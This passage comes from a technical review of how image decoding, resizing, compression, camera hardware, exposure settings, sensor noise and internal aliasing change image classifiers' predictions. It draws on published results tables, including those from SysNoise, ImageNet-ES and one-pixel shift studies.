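|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 76.5 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.2 | 72.1 |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| OpenCV bicubic | 76.2 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
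| OpenCV nearest | 74.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

The network trained on Pillow's bilinear images fell from 76.57% to 72.09% accuracy when OpenCV's nearest-pixel method prepared the test images. The network trained with the nearest-pixel method scored 76.09% on the same test images, only about half a point below 76.57%, even though this method discards most of the detail between the pixels it copies. The first network's 4.5-point drop therefore came mostly from the change of method between training and testing, not from the lost detail.

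Networks trained on smooth, antialiased images lost about four points of accuracy on nearest-pixel images, while the reverse change lowered accuracy by just over one point. OpenCV's bilinear function, which blends neighbouring pixels but does not antialias, was the safest choice for training. The network trained with it never fell more than 1.5 points below its best score.

The choice of library mattered more than the choice of interpolation method. The Pillow-bilinear network lost 1.23 points with OpenCV's bilinear function but only 0.06 with Pillow's bicubic one. Parmar and colleagues found similar results for image generators, where antialiasing also mattered far more than the kernel.

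The row for the network labelled "OpenCV bicubic" looks wrong. That network scored 74.8% with its own resizer and 76.5% with Pillow's bicubic function. Its scores in every column are within 0.2 points of those for the network trained with Pillow bicubic, so the two may have been trained on the same resized images by mistake. Every other network scored within a quarter of a point of its best result when tested with its own resizer.

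A second ResNet-50 in the 2021 study supports the main pattern. The researchers downloaded it from a public collection, and it scored 75.6% with Pillow's bilinear resizing, 75.0% with DALI and 70.6% with Pillow's nearest-pixel method. The ResNet-50 that did best with DALI lost only 0.6 points when Pillow bilinear gave way to Pillow nearest. The same design can thus lose 0.6 points or 5.0 from the same change of resizer, depending on how it learned. (The average resizing accuracies printed in the paper are about ten points too low, apparently because the researchers divided the sum of six scores by seven.)

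Phone photos could be more sensitive than these figures suggest. A typical ImageNet picture is about 500 pixels wide and shrinks by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 11.7 for the dog photo. A resizer without antialiasing therefore skips far fewer pixels in the ImageNet picture. Neither study tested phone-sized photos.

### Pairs of decoders

The matching experiment with decoders gave these accuracies:

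| Trained with | Tested with Pillow | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43 | 76.43 | 75.31 |
| OpenCV | 76.51 | 76.51 | 75.37 |
| FFmpeg | 75.73 | 75.66 | 76.32 |

Pillow and OpenCV are interchangeable here. The Pillow-trained network classified only two more of the 50,000 pictures correctly with Pillow than with OpenCV. FFmpeg seems to process pictures differently, since switching from Pillow to FFmpeg lowers accuracy by 1.12 points and switching from FFmpeg to Pillow lowers it by 0.59.

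However, the FFmpeg results may be unreliable, because they conflict with the test of 13 classifiers in the same 2021 paper, where FFmpeg and Pillow gave almost the same accuracy. The two FFmpeg scores, 75.310 and 75.368, also appear in an appendix to SysNoise as scores for an experimental decoder based on a neural network, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The test of 13 classifiers is better evidence, and it suggests that switching between these three decoders barely changes accuracy.

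### Earlier measurements of preprocessing errors

Before these studies, the team behind MLModelScope, a platform for running and comparing published networks, had measured a different set of changes. The group published its first results in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model*, where Dakkak and colleagues ran six well-known classifiers on the ImageNet validation set and altered one preprocessing step at a time. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MLModelScope*, reported the same figures again. Three of the classifiers gave these top-1 accuracies:

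| Network | Correct preprocessing | Red and blue swapped | Centre crop left out | Normalised before conversion to decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.41 | 67.44 | 78.27 | 78.41 |
| MobileNet | 73.27 | 59.22 | 71.26 | 73.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.38 | 63.21 | 75.87 | 77.40 |

Swapping the colours lowered the six networks' accuracy by 11 to 14 points, about ten times the drop from a typical change of decoder or resizer in SysNoise. Leaving out the crop lowered it by 0.1 to 2.0 points. The papers' text gives a range of 1.45% to 7.5% for the crop, but their table doesn't support it.

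Li and colleagues used a single picture to demonstrate the effect of changing the order of normalisation and conversion. Over the whole validation set, the order changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 points, so a striking example on one image is weak evidence of an average loss.

The group published no accuracy figures for decoders. When the preprocessing was fully documented, five of the six networks came within 0.04 points of their published top-1 accuracy, and Inception-v3 came within 0.36 points.

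### Larger mismatches in recent work

Some recent studies report much larger effects, but they change the images more than a switch of libraries would. In the October 2026 fetal head study by Gao and colleagues, squashing the handheld images to fit the network compressed the head by a factor of about 2.3 along one axis. The average error was 49.45 millimetres, compared with 16.59 millimetres when the researchers shrank the image evenly and filled the empty space with black.

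With squashed images, the network underestimated head size in all 18 cases. Across five training runs of the same network, the error had a standard deviation of 12.03 millimetres with squashed images and 0.57 millimetres with padded ones. Most of the remaining error has other causes, since even the best pipeline's error was far above the 2.34 millimetres that the network achieved on hospital scans.

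In *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (September 2026), Gavril, Arhire and Iftene trained one network on 11 kinds of small medical image, including chest X-rays and blood cells. Their first training images had a native size of 64 by 64 pixels, but the competition's test images were only 28 by 28, so the program enlarged them to match. The enlarged images had the right dimensions but were much blurrier than the training images.

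The network scored 0.57 when only the test images started at 28 pixels and 0.73 when the training images did too. The score combines precision and recall for each class, averages over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean over the 11 tasks, with 1 as the maximum. Results on colon tissue rose from 0.54 to 0.91, while results on retinal photographs rose only from 0.34 to 0.40. Training on worse images helped because they resembled the test images. The mismatched run was preliminary, so other settings may have contributed to the gain. The mismatch did not show up during development because the validation images came from the same source as the training images.

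The choice of preprocessing can affect accuracy even when training and test images are prepared the same way. In *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Schönfeld, Meert and Blockeel (2025) looked for defects in photos of products by comparing them with photos of faultless ones, always preparing both sets the same way. Normalising the pixel values raised the average detection score from 93.3 to 94.2 out of 100, probably because the ResNet-18 that summarised the images was trained on normalised images. Of seven earlier papers on the task with public code, four normalised the images, two did not and one had disabled the step.

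Detectors of AI-generated images are an extreme case because they rely on faint traces in the pixels. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) compares results on images resized to 512 pixels and at their native size. It measures the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For fakes from the generator BigGAN, one detector fell from 0.911 on resized images to 0.528 on native ones.

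Some of these changes don't show up in the average. Another version of the detector scored 0.740 overall with resizing and 0.735 without, but its score for BigGAN fell from 0.812 to 0.605. The individual scores are somewhat noisy because the comparison used 100 fakes per generator and 800 real pictures, but a change of 0.38 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Do the results apply to current image encoders?

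The newest networks in SysNoise date from around 2021. Many current systems use an image encoder, a large network that turns each image into an embedding for other programs to use. No published study appears to have repeated the SysNoise decoder and resizer swaps on encoders from 2025 and 2026, such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Shocher tested current versions of resizing libraries in October 2026, but on two small classifiers with older designs.

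Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They examined 47 networks, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and varied JPEG quality, sharpening, the amount of resizing and the interpolation method, but did not compare software libraries.

The researchers first trained a simple classifier to predict, from an image's embedding alone, how the image had been processed. For encoders trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier identified the JPEG quality, the sharpening or the amount of resizing on ImageNet pictures with more than 80% accuracy. The interpolation method was the hardest to identify, but for the best encoders the classifier still did well above the 25% expected from guessing among four methods. It was generally least accurate for encoders trained without captions or labels, such as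 DINOv2.

An encoder's embeddings could contain information about which resizer was used without causing more mistakes, so a second experiment tested the effect on classification. The researchers labelled each test image from the stored images with the most similar embeddings. In one condition, only stored images of the correct class had been processed the same way as the test image, and in another, only images of the wrong classes had. Shared processing made embeddings more similar, so it could raise accuracy in the first condition and lower it in the second. A collection that mixes images from several pipelines could therefore produce errors even if each pipeline worked well alone.

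The older results do not show how much accuracy a current encoder would lose if the preprocessing library changed. In SysNoise, larger networks usually lost less accuracy when the decoder or resizer changed, but larger plain vision transformers lost more from the colour round trip. Current encoders are mostly large vision transformers, so their size could make them less sensitive to decoders and resizers but more sensitive to the colour round trip.

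## How much do cameras, recompression and noise change predictions?

Changing the decoder or resizer usually lowers a classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Phones also differ in their lenses, sensors, image signal processors and compression settings. In their 2020 phone study, Cidon and colleagues measured the effect of these differences, first together and then one at a time.

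### Five phones in front of one screen

The researchers collected 1,537 pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks from Flickr, Amazon and their own cameras. They displayed the pictures on a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains and photographed them with five phones on a fixed mount: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, an LG K10, an HTC Desire 10 and a Motorola Moto G5. This produced 68,125 photos across five viewing angles. The same MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, labelled all of them.

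Accuracy was similar on every phone, but instability was 14–17%. To look for causes, the researchers processed raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung in different ways on a computer. They also ran the network on five other phones, using identical image files.

| What differed | Versions | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole phone | 5 phones | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality | 100, 85, 50 | 54.0%, 54.3%, 54.5% | 7.6% |
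| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF | 53.9%, 53.9%, 55.2%, 54.4% | 9.66% |
| Image processing software | ImageMagick, Photoshop | 54.75%, 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Chip and operating system | 5 phones, same files | Not given | 0.64% |

The separate figures overlap, so they do not add up to the total. The 14.11% is the most striking result because it comes from only two versions.

### Compression quality and file format

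Accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point across the three JPEG qualities and was highest on the most heavily compressed photos. Yet about one image in thirteen was classified correctly at one quality and incorrectly at another.

The format test also partly measures compression strength, because each format used its default settings. The average file was 6.49 megabytes as a PNG (which is lossless), 1.54 as a JPEG, 0.57 as an HEIF (the format iPhones use) and 0.29 as a WebP. It is therefore unclear how much of the 9.66% comes from the formats themselves.

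Recompression lowered average accuracy more in a 2026 test of two newer encoders. Liu and colleagues re-saved ImageNet pictures, which were already JPEGs, at qualities from 30 to 70. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to an average of 65.1% for a classifier based on OpenAI's CLIP, and from 86.6% to 84.6% for one based on Meta's DINOv2. On Food101, a collection of food photos in 101 categories, the losses were 4.6 and 2.9 percentage points, respectively.

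These qualities are lower than most apps use, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since quality 50 did no harm in the phone study. Image size is probably another reason. When a phone photo shrinks by a factor of 11.7, as the dog photo did, each 8 by 8 JPEG block becomes smaller than one pixel, and antialiased resizing averages away much of the damage. A typical ImageNet picture shrinks by a factor of only about 1.5, so each block still covers more than five pixels in each direction.

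### Image signal processors

No phone gave Cidon and colleagues full access to its image signal processor, so they instead converted the same raw photos with ImageMagick, a free image converter, and with Adobe Photoshop, and saved both results without compression. The network's accuracy was 4.79 percentage points lower on the Photoshop versions, whereas the compression changes did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. Given this gap and the instability of 14.11%, the network was right only on the ImageMagick version for about 9.5% of images and only on the Photoshop version for about 4.7%.

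The two programs may differ more or less than two phones' processors do. A second experiment suggests that image processing explains only a small part of the difference between real phones. The iPhone and the Samsung each saved a JPEG and a raw photo of the same scene, and ImageMagick applied the same conversion to both phones' raw photos. This reduced instability by only 11.5% on average, much less than retraining the network did. If the phones' own processing had caused most of the disagreements, the shared conversion should have removed most of them.

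The researchers' explanation is that a phone may already have partly processed its "raw" photos, so the experiment may not have removed all of the processing. The phones' lenses and sensors also differ, and no conversion program can fully correct for that. The study shows that image processing can cause as much instability as a change of phone, but not that it is the main cause in practice.

### Chips, operating systems and JPEG decoding

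For the last test, the researchers installed an app on five phones, from Samsung, Huawei, Google, Sony and Xiaomi, each with a different main chip. The app ran MobileNetV2 on a fixed set of JPEG files from Caltech101, a collection of object photos. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced identical labels and confidence scores. The results from the other three phones also matched one another but differed from those of the first two, and the total instability was 0.64%.

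All of that difference came from image decoding. The researchers compared hashes of the decoded images and found that the Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced different pixels from the other three. When they repeated the test with PNG files, which have only one correct decoding, the instability disappeared. The chips' arithmetic therefore had no measurable effect on whether answers were right.

This is a rare direct measurement of how many answers change when using a different ordinary JPEG decoder. About one image in 156 switched between right and wrong, less than a tenth of the rate for changes in compression quality. This fits the evidence from *SysNoise* that changing the decoder alone probably lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point or less.

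### Which images were unstable?

When the network's predictions differed between phones, its confidence was usually low, and almost the same for right answers as for wrong ones. In a noticeable group of exceptions, the network had very high confidence on one phone's photo and low confidence on the other's. A rule that flags only low-confidence answers would miss some of these.

The exact percentages probably do not carry over to other systems. MobileNetV2 is a small network from 2018, and smaller networks tend to be more sensitive to preprocessing. The objects came from only five classes, and instability varied considerably between them. A network that is right on only about 60% of photos also has many borderline images, where a small change can flip the prediction. A photographed screen is flat, emits light and has a pixel grid that can create patterns in the photo, so a test with real objects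 could give higher or lower figures.

### What sensor noise looks like

Predictions can also differ between photos taken with the same phone. Cidon and colleagues photographed a water bottle twice with a Galaxy S10, about a second apart, without touching the phone. MobileNetV2 classified one photo as "water bottle" and the other as "bubble". Random sensor noise is the likely cause, although the camera may also have slightly adjusted its focus or exposure.

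Sensor noise has two main parts. Shot noise exists because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A cell that receives *N* photons on average will typically be off by about √*N*. Read noise comes from the electronics that measure each cell's charge, and is about equally strong in bright and dark areas. If the read noise is *r*, in the same units, the combined standard deviation is

√(*N* + *r*²)

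With *r* = 3, a bright cell with 2,500 photons has a standard deviation of 50.1, or 2% of its signal. A dark cell with 25 photons has a standard deviation of 5.8, but that is 23% of its signal. This is why photos taken in dim light look grainy.

Most tests use simpler noise. To every colour value in a finished picture, they add a random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is the same for bright and dark pixels. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, defend this choice by arguing that the sum of many small disturbances tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and that noise from heat and readout is common in real cameras.

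Noise in a finished photo depends on brightness and is also correlated between neighbouring pixels, whereas the standard test adds independent noise to each pixel. Demosaicing spreads each cell's error to neighbouring pixels, and noise reduction can turn fine grain into soft blotches. Tone adjustments can also amplify the noise in shadows.

Resizing also removes much of a phone photo's noise before the network receives it. Kim and colleagues prove that shrinking an image by a factor *s* with antialiasing reduces the variance of independent noise roughly in proportion to 1/*s*². If a resizer averages 137 pixels into one, noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels falls to about 0.9. A bilinear resizer with a fixed kernel combines at most four pixels, so about 5 levels remain, and copying the nearest pixel leaves all 10. The reduction is smaller in real photos, where noise in neighbouring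 pixels is correlated, but the choice of resizer still matters. Tests that add noise to pictures already close to the network's input size leave out most of this effect.

### What noise experiments have found

In 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four image classifiers in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. Blur and noise did more harm than the other degradations they tried, which included lower contrast and two types of compression. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared networks with people in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but did very badly on others. Even training on images with black and white specks did not prepare a network for another kind of random noise.

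Current encoders handle mild noise much better. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.10 of the full range, or about 5 to 26 levels out of 255. On ImageNet, the CLIP classifier lost 2.4 points on average and the DINOv2 classifier lost 0.9. On Food101, CLIP lost 5.4 points and DINOv2 lost 4.4. The comparison between the encoders is not entirely fair, because the DINOv2 classifier's final layer was trained on labelled images, while the CLIP classifier matched images to category names.

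Kim and colleagues used far stronger noise, from 51 to 112 levels, on 1,174 publicly available networks. In one family of vision transformers with the same training recipe, the accuracy drop shrank steadily with size:

| Size of vision transformer | Without noise | With noise | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.46% | 40.34% | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.39% | 62.43% | 19.0 |
| Base | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.3 |
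| Large | 85.84% | 76.62% | 9.2 |

The paper's main measure is how far a network moves up or down the accuracy ranking when noise is added. By that measure, networks that began as CLIP were much more sensitive than those trained only on labelled images. The two groups differed less in how much accuracy they lost. Among eight networks of the same design, the four that began as CLIP lost 16.5 points on average and the other four lost 15.4.

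Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness against noise to its normalisation step. CLIP divides colour values by about 0.26, while many other vision transformers divide by 0.5, so the same noise is up to 1.91 times as large in CLIP's input. But the picture's colour contrast grows by the same factor, so the noise is no stronger relative to the picture, and a network could in principle compensate in its first layer.

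The experiments partly support the explanation. The researchers retrained several networks to recognise pet breeds and then tested them on noisy images. Replacing CLIP's normalisation constants with 0.5 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 77.3% for OpenAI's original version, and from 76.3% to 87.2% for a version with extra training on labelled images. A network of the same design trained only on labelled images scored 89.2% with the same constants. Normalisation accounted for well under half of the gap for the original version, but most of it for the version with extra training.

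### ImageNet-ES: changing the light and the camera settings

These noise tests all alter a finished picture. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead changed the conditions under which a camera took the picture. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed them about 202,000 times, with two ceiling lamps on or off. They named the resulting dataset ImageNet-ES, for "environment" and "sensor".

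For the test half, the camera took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combined three values each of ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal), shutter speed (how long it collects light) and aperture (how wide the lens opens).

A screen emits its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photos of objects that do not emit light, under six lighting arrangements. The next table gives top-1 accuracy on both datasets. "Manual" is the average over all 27 settings.

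| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, manual | Diverse, automatic | Diverse, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.2 | 51.8 | 58.3 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |
| Average of 12 networks | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 |

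These losses are many times larger than those from changing the decoder or resizer. The manual averages include extreme settings that left some photos almost black or white, which are corruptions rather than benign differences. But automatic exposure is ordinary camera use, and with it even the best network lost 10 points on the screen photos and 32 on the others.

Both papers say automatic exposure gave poor results because it is designed to please human viewers. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because most training photos also came from cameras designed to please people. The scenes were probably also difficult for the camera's light meter, for example a bright screen in a dark room. Automatic exposure may well give better results in ordinary daylight.

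A good camera setting recovered most of the lost accuracy. With the manual setting that worked best on the test photos, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% on ImageNet-ES, and EfficientNet-B0, which has about 5 million weights, reached 83.8%. EfficientNet-B0's score was higher than OpenCLIP-h's with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many weights. But the best setting depended on the network, the object and the light. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting.

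Neither paper reports instability, but the 2025 results put a lower limit on it. If someone who knew the correct answers chose the best of the 27 settings for each image, the 12 networks would average 95.4% accuracy on ImageNet-ES. The share of images that a network classifies correctly at every setting cannot exceed its average accuracy across settings, 65.6%. On average, the networks must therefore classify at least 29.8% of images correctly at some settings and incorrectly at others. The same calculation gives at least 55.9% for ImageNet-ES Diverse.

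### What simulated corruptions miss

Training on artificial distortions improves results on tests that use such distortions, but it may not improve results on real photos. Baek, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with different additions to its usual images, then tested it on ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions are simulated.

| Added during training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
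|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple colour changes and strong artificial distortions | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real photos from the ImageNet-ES studio | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with strong artificial distortions raised accuracy by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, the simulated test, but lowered it by 1.3 points on the real photos. Testing only on ImageNet-C would therefore have made the network look more robust in general. Part of the gain from training on real photos may come from familiarity with the room and camera, because the training and test photos were taken in the same studio.

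One physical reason for the difference is that a sensor cell can record only a limited amount of light. Suppose two parts of a white shirt have true brightnesses of 300 and 400 on a scale where the sensor stops at 255. The camera records 255 for both, and the fold between them disappears. Halving the exposure time brings the fold back, because the camera then records 150 and 200, whereas halving the brightness of the finished picture gives 127.5 for both. Software that brightens or darkens a finished picture cannot reproduce a change in exposure, because the detail is already missing.

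Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested whether simulated exposure changes could improve CLIP's accuracy. A version of CLIP that scored 87.6% on the original pictures scored 48.98% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure and 37.65% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Seven methods that adjust CLIP to each new photo raised the ImageNet-ES score to between 52.70% and 58.17%. Also giving these methods copies of the photo with altered brightness, hue and saturation lowered all seven ImageNet-ES scores, by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

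Retaking the photo with different settings worked much better. When Baek and colleagues took 27 shots of each scene and kept the one that gave the network's most confident prediction, the average accuracy of the 12 networks rose from 59.8% to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

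## Why can a barely visible change alter a prediction?

A prediction changes when another class's score overtakes the top class's, so the effect of a change to the image depends on the gap between the two scores and on how much the change shifts that gap. Researchers have two main explanations for why small changes can shift it so much. One is that networks sample their internal signals too coarsely, and the other is that their weights fit the particular kind of image that the training pipeline produced.

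### How far a change moves the margin

For a network that takes 224 by 224 pixel images, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The gradient of the margin, *g*, is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the margin rises as the corresponding input number increases. If a change *d* is small enough for these rates to stay roughly constant, the new margin is

m(x + d) ≈ m(x) + g·d

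where g·d means multiplying each entry of *g* by the matching entry of *d* and adding up the results. The runner-up takes over when g·d is below −m.

Suppose *d* is independent random noise with standard deviation *s* in every number. Then g·d is a sum of many independent terms with an average of zero and a variance of s²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Such a sum is close to a bell curve, so

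flip probability = Φ(−m / (s‖g‖))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

For example, two photos might each have ‖g‖ = 0.02 per grey level. The dog photo from earlier has a margin of 0.02 for "husky" over "malamute", and the other photo, a clear picture, has a margin of 0.30.

| Noise, in grey levels | Unsure image, m = 0.02 | Confident image, m = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
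| 1 | 15.9% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 30.9% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 42.1% | 0.13% |

Noise too faint to see changes the first answer about one time in six and almost never changes the second. This agrees with the phone study by Cidon and colleagues, in which most unstable predictions had low confidence.

Noise moves a margin little because most of its effects cancel. One-level noise has a length of √150,528, or about 388 levels, but typically moves the margin by only 0.02, since the cosine of the angle between the noise and the gradient is around 1/388. A change of the same length with a cosine of 0.01 would move the margin by 0.078, almost four times the husky's lead. A change nearly perpendicular to the gradient can therefore move the margin much more than noise does. The direction of a change made by ordinary software depends on the software's arithmetic, whereas an attacker searches for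 the most effective direction.

### Why software differences are not random noise

Two decoders produce the same difference every time they read the same file, so whether the prediction flips for a given photo and network is also the same every time. A flip rate is the share of photos for which g·d falls below −m.

The differences are also unevenly spread over the picture. *SysNoise* mapped them and found that resizing and colour conversion often changed pixels at the edges and corners of objects. Decoder differences were less regular, looking random in some pictures and following edges in others. If the network is also more sensitive to edges, a change of a given size is more likely to alter the prediction. Suppose that 5% of the pixels contain the entire difference and half of the gradient's squared length. The margin then typically moves √10, or about 3.2, times as far as it would with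 evenly spread noise of the same total length, and the husky's flip probability rises from 16% to 38%.

Most importantly, the differences resemble one another across images. A resizer that produces slightly softer pictures does so for every photo, so its effect on margins need not average out to zero. To see what follows, define the lead of the correct class as its score minus the best score of any other class, so that the lead is negative when the network is wrong. If leads near zero are evenly spread with density *p*, and a preprocessing change moves each lead by an amount δ that doesn't depend on the lead itself, then

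accuracy drop = −p · (average of δ)

instability = p · (average of |δ|)

A change that raises the correct class's lead on some images and lowers it equally on others causes instability without loss of accuracy. The different JPEG qualities in the phone study had almost exactly this effect. Switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop lowered accuracy by 4.79 points with an instability of 14.11%, a ratio of 0.34. Under these assumptions, the average drop in the correct class's lead was about a third as large as the average change in either direction.

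A difference with a regular pattern can also be less harmful than noise. The clearest case in Shocher's resizing experiment was Pillow's bilinear function with MobileNetV3, where noise was more harmful than repeated resizing and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 11.6 to 31.1 percentage points. For most of the other library functions tested on this network, the interval included zero or barely excluded it.

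The linear model works only for small changes. It cannot explain the phone photos on which the network had very high confidence with one phone and low confidence with another. It also doesn't fit a one-pixel shift well, because shifting a sharp black-and-white edge can change the pixels beside it by the full 255 levels. Finally, it uses the network's gradient but doesn't explain why the network is so sensitive to some ordinary changes.

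### Aliasing inside the network

Convolutional networks were expected to be insensitive to small shifts. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so if the image moves by one pixel, the grid of filter responses (the feature map) should move with it. Averaging over the whole map would then give the same result wherever the object is.

The reasoning fails because networks shrink their feature maps along the way. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second position. This is the same operation as resizing with a kernel that is too narrow, and it causes the same aliasing. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest value in each small group. Take this row, and treat its ends as joined:

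0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

Max-pooling the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the same pattern by one position before pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which doubles the average output.

The strides of a network's layers multiply. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 map, so its combined stride is 32. Only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to move the values in the final map without otherwise changing them, and even these shifts change what appears at the edges of the image.

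*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) shows that shrinking a feature map is harmless if the remaining samples are enough to reconstruct the values between them. By the classical sampling theorem, this requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern in the map. A detector that responds strongly only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre violates this condition, because a stride of two may skip the one position where it responds strongly. A detector with a broad response meets the condition, because neighbouring positions also respond and the total stays the same when the eye shifts slightly.

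### One-pixel shifts in convolutional networks

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect by running each of six trained networks, from two software libraries, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures before and after a one-pixel shift or enlargement. They made the change in four ways. In the crop test, they cut a random square from the picture and resized it to the network's input size, then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. In the other three tests, they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a larger canvas, and then either moved it by one pixel on a black background, moved it by one pixel on a background filled in from nearby colours, or enlarged it by one pixel.

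The table gives the share of pictures whose top prediction changed in two of the tests.

| Network | Shifted crop | Small picture shifted on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |

The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from the test with small pictures, which look unlike anything in training. The crop test is closer to ordinary preprocessing. In that test, the probability of the top class still changed by about 0.04 on average for the PyTorch networks, so predictions did not flip only when two classes had almost equal scores.

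Two further experiments support aliasing as a cause. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features at different depths of each network. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of answers based on early layers, but the share rose with depth, as expected if aliasing is a cause. They also trained two small networks, one with strides and one without, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. Both were about 80% accurate, and the one without strides gave the same answer at every position.

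Zhang tested the standard remedy of blurring each feature map slightly before shrinking it. In the max-pooling example, this changes the two outputs to [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which now have the same average. Zhang retrained nine ImageNet networks with the blur. The results below are for ResNet-50 with the widest of three filters.

| Measure | Standard | With blur |
|---|---|---|
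| Top-1 accuracy | 76.16% | 77.04% |
| Different answers for two random shifts | 10.80% | 8.69% |
| ImageNet-P, average flip probability | 7.92% | 6.90% |
| ImageNet-P, scale changes | 11.32% | 9.45% |
| ImageNet-P, brightness changes | 3.03% | 3.15% |
| ImageNet-C, error on JPEG compression | 46.32% | 42.84% |

Accuracy rose slightly in all nine networks, which Zhang had not expected, since blurring removes information. Stability also improved, but about four fifths of the disagreements between shifted copies remained, so either the blur didn't remove all the aliasing or much of the sensitivity has another cause.

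A small shift can still change a prediction when a network blurs its data before shrinking it, because thresholds in the network's layers can create new fine detail after the blur. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single bright point that produces the samples 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and shrinking, or 1, 6, 1, 0 if it starts one position to the left. Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. When they tested Zhang's networks, which use this blur, a one-pixel shift of a small picture still changed about 15% of predictions.

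### Newer networks

Later designs remove more of the aliasing. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) reports that deeper feature maps contain more fine detail, and therefore adjusts the blur to the depth of the layer. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead uses the feature map's content to choose which positions to keep. The chosen positions shift with the image, so the prediction stays exactly the same without any blur. This guarantee covers circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other, but cameras and cropping don't produce such shifts.

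In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They resized each picture to 256 pixels and moved the 224-pixel crop by one pixel, so the crop lost one row or column and gained another. They checked the predicted class and whether the network's embedding still had the same closest match among 1,300 pictures of that class.

| Network | Class changes, random shift | Class changes for at least one shift | Closest match changes, random shift |
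|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

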